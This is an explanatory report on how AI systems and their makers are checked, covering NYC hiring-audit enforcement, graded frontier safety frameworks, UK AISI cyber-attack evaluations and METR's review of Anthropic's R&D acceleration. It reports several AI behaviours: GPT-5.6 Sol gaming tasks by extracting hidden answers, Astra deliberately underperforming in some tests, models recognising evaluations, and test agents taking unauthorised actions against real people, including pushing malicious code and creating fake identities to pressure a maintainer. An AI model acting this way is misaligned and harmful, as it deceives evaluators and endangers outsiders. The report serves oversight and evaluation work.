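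A regulator could catch weak audits by reading them closely. In a December 2025 report, the New York State Comptroller, whose office reviews the work of public agencies, called DCWP's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's complaint line never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt recount in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

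DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, the data, and how companies had posted the results. DCWP had made little use of its formal investigation procedures or of the city's technology experts. Its commissioner had told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

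Researchers had already identified all 32 companies as having posted an audit, so even a perfect review would have missed any employer that used a tool and posted nothing. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Its lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since many complaints may never reach it and it rarely looks for violations itself.

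### Grading twelve safety frameworks

Frontier developers' risk frameworks are easier to find, and reviewers can compare them line by line. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, who worked at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

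Each criterion has its own checklist. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, such as a level of economic damage from cyberattacks. The graders gave 0% if the framework did not mention the subject of a criterion, 50% for a moderately detailed treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one, with four other possible scores in between. They marked down phrases such as "we may consider" because these do not commit the company to anything. One researcher scored the criteria on identifying, analysing and treating risk, another scored those on governance, and two more checked the results for consistency. They published the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 scores, so a company or critic can challenge any of them.

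Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion, was 54% overall.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | A common gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet |
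| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | No measurable statement of how much risk is acceptable |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Research directions instead of specific measures against loss of control |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | No senior executive dedicated to risk, and little role for internal audit |

The governance scores are the most damaging to the companies because developers already know how to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit team, whereas they can reasonably say that nobody yet knows how to estimate some AI risks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, although the peer ceiling shows that stronger governance commitments were feasible.

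The overall percentages need more caution because the benchmark is deliberately demanding and the researchers chose the weights. Their ranking also differs from others. They placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. AI Lab Watch also counted evidence outside the frameworks, such as safety research. SaferAI disclosed a conflict of interest, having helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third with 24%.

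### Why a high grade does not show that a safeguard works

Stelling and colleagues graded whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds but set them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. It could also score well for promising an outside audit, then hire an auditor who lacks the necessary skill or independence. Even a score of 100% would not show whether the company's filters stop an attacker.

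A company can also break its promises. xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. Grades can also be too low, because a company with strong internal practices may publish little about them.

Companies can change the text of their frameworks. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version in August 2025. The researchers note that Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. Anthropic's top score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced.

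Still, the graders criticised companies for promising to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, which became a problem for OpenAI when Astra reached Critical. A careful reader of OpenAI's framework could have spotted the gap more than a year earlier, without access to the model.

### When a checklist item becomes evidence

Checklists are more useful than critics of "box-ticking" usually acknowledge. Four researchers graded twelve companies from about a hundred pages of public text, without the access or fees that an audit requires. Applying the same questions to every company also makes missing answers easy to spot. Checklists can also cover who can veto a model's release and whether anyone checks the safety team's work, which testing the model cannot show.

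Written duties are also easier to enforce than vague ones. A regulator can fine an employer for failing to post an audit without first proving that its tool discriminates. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's experience suggests that this advantage depends on whether the regulator can tell who is covered and has the staff to check.

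A checklist item provides evidence about a system when it requires a test result that could have been unfavorable. Local Law 144 includes such an item, the impact ratio. When calculated from an employer's own records, the ratio could be 0.95 or 0.33, and the employer cannot change it by writing a better policy. A ratio based on random scores provides no evidence about the tool, even though it can be reported in the same field of the form.

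Safety frameworks could include similar items. A developer can satisfy a requirement to "test safeguards against expert attackers" by stating in one sentence that it intends to do so. If it must report how long the attackers took to break the safeguards, and on which version of the model, it has to run the test and may get an embarrassing result. That result will constrain the developer only if someone has set a pass mark in advance and the developer cannot withhold a failure. New York set no pass mark, and employers there could withhold a bad audit with little risk of getting caught.

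## Testing what a model can do: the UK AI Security Institute's cyber evaluations

The British government employs staff to test frontier models at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed its name in February 2025. AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems, partly to find out what they can do in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

The Last Ones, a cyber test from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), simulates an attack on a company network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Reading Anthropic's policies would not have revealed this capability. But the result depends on how AISI set up the test, and with only ten attempts, chance could have affected the success rate a lot.

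### From access to a finished task

AISI needs the developer's cooperation before it can start testing a model. According to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, testers should get both the version of the model the public will use and a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They should also be able to switch off filters, retrain the model, and talk to the staff who know it best.

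The testers then choose a threat and work out how a model could contribute to it. If they are worried about inexperienced criminals, for example, their prompts should sound like a beginner's. The Last Ones covers a different threat, in which a model attacks a small company by itself after someone has given it access to the network. It doesn't test whether the model could break in from outside.

AISI tries to write down its methods and draft its report before it gets access to a model, a practice known as preregistration. This saves time when a release is close and makes it harder for testers to change their standard after seeing the results. Early on, AISI also hoped to define in advance which results would put a model over a capability threshold.

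The Last Ones has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it. AISI counts completed steps as well as finished attacks. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished the attack. If AISI had recorded only finished attacks, Opus 4.6 would have scored zero, the same as a model that failed at the first step.

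AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack, but such estimates can be well off. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a separate set of shorter tasks. The institute timed human experts on just over a third of these tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or more, and AISI had few human timings for those six.

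### How hard the testers try

Elicitation is the part of a capability test most likely to go wrong unnoticed. AISI gave each attempt at The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit, so it would probably have done better with a larger budget.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied this problem at AISI across seven sets of tasks and up to 12 models. They gave models ten to a thousand times the usual compute budget, and let them summarise their earlier work when they ran out of memory and submit new answers after failing. Performance improved substantially on several sets of tasks, including the cyber ones, and newer models usually gained more from large budgets. A test with a fixed small budget can therefore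 underestimate each new model by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a range of budgets instead of a single score.

To track progress over time, AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens for each of its shorter tasks. Without this cap, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a trend. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The cap makes models easier to compare, but a developer should not use a capped score to argue that its model is safe.

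Testers can also overestimate a model by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, advises outside evaluators to use separate tasks for tuning and scoring, run each task several times, report the uncertainty, record whether safeguards were on, and read transcripts for signs of cheating. The guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes with ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union.

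This is useful advice for new evaluators, but the network excluded tests of safeguards and of AI agents from the guidance. The Last Ones tests an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes many actions on its own. Evaluators can apply much of the advice to agents, but they need other guidance on designing the simulated environment, where some of the worst mistakes of 2026 occurred.

### What ten attempts can rule out

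If each attempt at The Last Ones has the same chance of success and no attempt affects another, 3 successes in 10 attempts give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. A model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of ten-attempt tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval for that result is 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the older checkpoint's. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, there would be about a 37% chance of a gap at least this large, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one could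 not finish it. The newer one was therefore probably better, but the results do not establish that it was twice as good.

Failures are harder to interpret. If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that it fails all ten attempts is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Ten failures in a row are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a model that succeeds about a quarter of the time.

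This matters because a developer often needs to show that its model is below a threshold, and an attacker can try more than once. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten attempts in about 60% of tests, but an attacker who ran it 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one success. To rule out a success rate above 5% with 95% confidence, testers need 59 consecutive failures, and to rule out one above 1% they need 299.

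That many runs would be affordable for automated tests. AISI's costs for a harder test in December suggest that 299 runs would cost around $50,000 in computing, though failed runs may cost more than successful ones. The time available before a release may limit testing more than money does. More runs would not fix weak elicitation, and they would reduce uncertainty only about this one network. A model that fails on The Last Ones every time might still succeed on a different company's systems.

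Mythos Preview's three completed attacks, by contrast, showed that it could take over The Last Ones, but not whether it could take over a well-defended network, because the test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### A harder network, solved at the first attempt

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-defended network, with help from the security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its designers added stronger security controls and did not plant a route for the attacker to find. They predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

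On 1 December 2026 the institute announced that two models had already done so. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An infrastructure fault cut short one further run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, at the same 95% standard, so luck played little part in the result.

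The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks.

The test had important gaps. Zero Energy had automated defences, but no people or AI systems watching for an attack. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real companies. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quoted the NCSC's Peter Haigh as saying the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He added that many real networks may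 be less secure than the simulated one.

Zero Energy provides outside evidence on a judgement that OpenAI had made largely by itself. It comes close to directly testing the automated attacks that define the High level in OpenAI's framework. According to CursDeGuvernare's Romanian news report *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, the models' behaviour supported OpenAI's view that both had reached Critical. It did support that view, but the test involved only one small network, and the definition requires "many" critical systems.

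The test was also useful only very briefly. Once every new model passes a test, evaluators can no longer use it to tell which models are more dangerous, and AISI had already had this problem with its shorter tasks. AISI plans a new version of Zero Energy with better isolation and separate starting points inside and outside the network. If a test takes five months to build and stops being useful when the next model arrives, evaluators will spend more and more of their time without a test that can distinguish between the best models.

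### Capability is not the same as access

AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for Zero Energy, so the results measure the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* includes OpenAI's reply that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections.

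OpenAI is right to draw that distinction, but the distinction needs its own evidence. To test safeguards, evaluators start with the public version and measure how much effort it takes to get forbidden help from it. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate in OpenAI's jailbreak tests is this kind of result. Combining it with AISI's 12 successes in 12 would not give the risk of a real attack, because an attacker can keep trying prompts and may need only one that works.

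Safeguard test results also go out of date sooner than capability results, because a developer can repair a filter within days, or weaken it by accident, while the model's underlying ability stays the same. Safeguards on a closed model also don't stop people from using open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. AISI found that recent leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap also holds for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a similarly capable open-weight model would become available between January and April 2027, and anyone could remove its refusals. Good safeguards on Astra would then have given defenders several months to prepare.

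### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

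| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out removes the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative. METR did not consider any of the estimates robust, but it still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, partly because of other test scores that OpenAI had shared with METR.

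In a hacking test, cheating is even harder to define, because finding a route that the designers overlooked is part of the skill. AISI counted the Zero Energy runs as successes despite a setup error, which it disclosed. That was reasonable, since real networks have setup errors too, but the result does not amount to a break-in from outside.

Models can also behave differently when they notice they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation, and the international guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. This mainly weakens reassuring results, because a model can fail on purpose, as Astra did in some of OpenAI's tests, but can't fake a successful takeover of a simulated network.

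### When tests reached real systems

A model that mistakes a real environment for a simulation creates the opposite danger. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

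AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cyber challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but said that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, so they had not escaped. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within its limits, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the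 agents as they worked.

Other testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic's models reached real systems during misconfigured tests involving Irregular, an AI security firm, and Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models had breached three organisations. Anthropic explained that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected it to the internet. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise and kept going after its reasoning had flagged a problem. OpenAI's agents were also taking a cyber evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in July.

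Claude had false information about where it was, which makes its behaviour easier to explain but no less dangerous, whereas AISI could not yet say when its agents had understood that they were acting in the real world. In both incidents, the testers had removed safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and then relied too much on the models to stay within bounds.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of test design. Zero Energy ran offline with separate monitoring. Anthropic gave METR access to its transcripts and staff for an outside investigation lasting at least eight weeks, and AISI planned to have METR review AISI's own incident.

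Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. The Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access, but a weaker model might fail offline and succeed with a connection. Testers who want to rule out a capability may therefore have to build a realistic imitation of the internet or closely supervise a limited connection. The setup error in Zero Energy did no harm, but it shows that AISI was still making configuration mistakes after its review.

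### How independent is a government tester?

AISI avoids the most familiar conflict of interest because it does not depend on fees from the developers it tests, and its staff do not earn more if a model reaches the market. In its early account of its methods, the institute claimed that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts, but that description only partly fits AISI.

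Developers give AISI access voluntarily, whereas European Union law gives regulators some power to demand it. A company that disliked AISI's findings could offer its next model late or with fewer permissions. AISI describes itself as a constructive partner to developers and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models fall within its remit. Such cooperation helps testers understand a model, but it also gives them a reason to keep the developer's goodwill.

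The government has its own interests in AISI's results. It uses AISI's work for national security and may have good reasons to keep some findings secret. It also decides how to use the results politically. Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the Zero Energy findings before a speech on 30 November in which he called for limits on AI. His office published AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) the same day, and the test results were announced publicly a day later. A government seeking support for a policy benefits from a striking result, although the timing does not make the results less accurate.

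Outsiders also have limited means of questioning the institute. When Scientific American asked about the July incident, AISI declined interviews and the government did not make its staff available. But AISI published an account of its own failures detailed enough for critics to use against it. It also disclosed the error that had made Zero Energy easier than intended, even though doing so weakened its most dramatic finding of the year.

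METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol has different strengths and weaknesses. METR is not part of any government, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change the post's conclusions or tone, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

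Timing also limits AISI's influence. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra but published its results about two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, but until they were published, customers and organisations that might be attacked had to rely on the company's word.

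## Checking a company's own evidence: METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

AISI can test a model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated network to attack. Outsiders have no similar test for whether AI is speeding up a company's research, because most of the evidence is in the company's internal records. Anthropic gives its own account of this danger in its risk reports. METR reviewed the reports' claims about research speed in May and November. Both times, it agreed that the danger was low but criticized how Anthropic had presented the evidence.

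### The claim under review

If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, each new generation could arrive faster than the one before. METR worries that extreme and risky capabilities could then appear suddenly, leaving little time to test for them or build safeguards. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, and the company has claimed that its models have not reached a dangerous level.

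Anthropic's August 2026 public risk report acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). That figure is less precise than it sounds, because it depends on how the company measures progress, which period it compares with, and how it separates AI's contribution from everything else that changed.

### May 2026: a sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

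Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. It argued that the risk of any of them causing a catastrophe by automating research and development, in AI or any other field, was very low. The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6. METR read the report and some non-public material, and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its claim.

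One problem was the survey's small size. Suppose, as an invented example, that 15 researchers answer and none of them thinks the model could automate their work. At the usual 95% confidence level, as many as 18% of the company's researchers could still think so. If one of the 15 says yes, that upper limit rises to 28%. A small survey can also miss the one team that has found a much better way of using the model.

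Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which favoured its conclusion. In a small survey, one answer can noticeably change the result. METR called the mistake a significant issue with how the report presented its evidence. METR's summary did not suggest that Anthropic had done this on purpose.

METR also criticised the framing of the survey and asked for more finely graded answers. If researchers can only say whether a model could replace a colleague, for example, they cannot report that it now does half of the colleague's work. Similarly, METR found that Anthropic's wider argument missed the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating it completely.

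If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields.

Those are reasonable grounds for trusting a model that many outsiders have used for months. But Anthropic did not have this evidence when it released Opus 4.6, so its conclusion was sounder than the argument it gave. And outsiders cannot supply such evidence about a model that only the company's staff can use.

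METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and wrote a second review that accounted for the expected changes. It still recommended the original review to readers, because that one assessed Anthropic's original submission. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

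### Why staff estimates are hard to use

METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey. Measuring the effect directly is also difficult. In a METR experiment in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) thought it likely that AI was helping developers more by early 2026, but its follow-up experiment provided only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

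Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, based on a staff survey, and called the figure consistent with its own experience, but it was unclear what the figure meant. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the literal reading, in which the model would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding, and calls it very unlikely.

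Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated the effect of coding agents from the amount of code merged instead of from opinions. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic models, Kwa calculated that if each line was as good as before and the code was no wordier, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Kwa also disclosed that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had.

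By October 2026, the staff estimates were much larger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported in informal Slack polls that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's news report *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) said METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Staff had put little effort into their answers, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

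Suppose half the time in a research project goes to steps that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half goes to steps that take as long as before, such as waiting for a model to train. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of the original time, so it runs only about 1.85 times as fast. Employees who do the faster steps could truthfully report a twelvefold speedup even though the company's rate of progress had not quite doubled.

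### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR needed better evidence than a survey, and Anthropic gave it much more access for the next assessment, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) put the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly 28 weeks of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews with key Anthropic employees.

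*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's list of what else it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing used in training, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, headcounts, staff surveys, and the amount of code written by different teams. METR also met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who it believed knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the speed-up. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

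METR published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

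METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more compute, but that growth had not sped up enough to explain the results. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

People still directed the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which carries an Associated Press story, quoted METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers had described early signs of such contributions. Research had sped up substantially long before AI could do all of it, a possibility the February report had missed.

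### How solid is the 1.9x estimate?

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty, because METR also had to choose how to analyse the scores. According to Bot Mutiny, reasonable alternative choices gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic had barely accelerated, to 2.9.

One of those choices was whether to include models from other developers. Including them reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. In the first case, some of the apparent acceleration could come from a poor baseline.

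The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic's technical report on another model, Haiku 5.5, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. thezvi pointed out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

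Benchmarks also favour work that is easy to check. A model may improve quickly at tasks with a clear right answer but more slowly at choosing which research to pursue, so METR could be overstating the acceleration. METR could also be understating the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the index had sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects.

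The METR staff who did the assessment were also divided. Most had come to believe that progress was about twice as fast as before, but considerable disagreement remained, according to a German translation of METR's text republished in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR had considered a marked acceleration surprising, because research usually gets harder and progress had depended heavily on adding computing power. Most of the team accepted it after seeing the internal data, which is some evidence that the data were persuasive, but readers have to take this on trust because they cannot see what changed the team's minds.

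### Had Anthropic crossed its threshold?

METR also reviewed the August risk report and could compare its public and private versions. Anthropic had stated publicly that the speed-up was not yet a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

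METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private version's figures for one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public sentence was not false, since it matched the company's central estimate. But a gap of 0.03 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these measurements, and readers could not tell from the sentence how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

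In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early-warning threshold by then. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted by thezvi. She wrote that, on her own reading of the November report and Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

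The answer depends partly on what "a factor of 2" means. Suppose progress runs at 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which added to the earlier rate gives 1.72. Other causes contribute the remaining 0.18, so without AI the company would progress at 1.18 times its earlier rate. AI therefore makes progress 1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

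The table repeats this calculation for both ends of METR's confidence interval, keeping AI's share at 80%. The last column gives the total acceleration at which each version of the threshold would reach 2.

| What the factor compares | If progress is 1.5x | If progress is 1.9x | If progress is 2.8x | Total needed to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress now with progress in the past | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2.80 | 2.00 |
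| The past rate plus AI's contribution with the past rate | 1.40 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 2.25 |
| Progress now with progress now if there were no AI | 1.36 | 1.61 | 2.06 | 2.67 |

Anthropic's wording in August was closest to the last row. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company compared the pace of its research with the pace it would have without AI. The figures in that row are probably somewhat low, because staff were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so the earlier rate already includes some speedup from AI. The 80% share is only METR's guess, and AI's share may have grown over the year.

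None of the three versions reaches 2 at the central estimate, but all of them do at the top of the interval. More careful measurement would narrow the range, but Anthropic also has to specify which comparison it means and how sure it must be before it treats the threshold as crossed. OpenAI took precautions in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. By that standard, a company that privately thinks it has plausibly passed a factor of 2 should not reassure the public that it has not.

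### What METR could publish

Under the terms of the November assessment, Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's public report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could also state its highest-level conclusions freely.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret. METR itself thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal for questions this important.

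METR found no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new methods that would significantly hold back progress in the next 12 months. This is one of its most alarming findings, because without such a bottleneck, research that has sped up could keep accelerating. But METR had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and was not confident in its assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which is a serious loss for anyone trying to predict what happens next, because other experts cannot look for bottlenecks that METR missed.

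Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he said Anthropic was not revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up because the information was commercially sensitive and publishing it could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

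The second reason is a good one for withholding some of the evidence. If Anthropic has found a more efficient way to train models, describing it publicly could cause the acceleration METR worries about. A rival seems unlikely to learn much from a survey result or a rough estimate of AI's share of the gains. Because commercial and safety reasons both favour secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which one led to a particular redaction.

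Anthropic's interest in the headline number is less clear. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, in what could be the largest offering ever. Fast progress may attract investors, but it may also worry regulators, and Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Anthropic let METR publish findings that contradicted the company's own public report, which is some evidence of METR's independence and of Anthropic's willingness to accept criticism.

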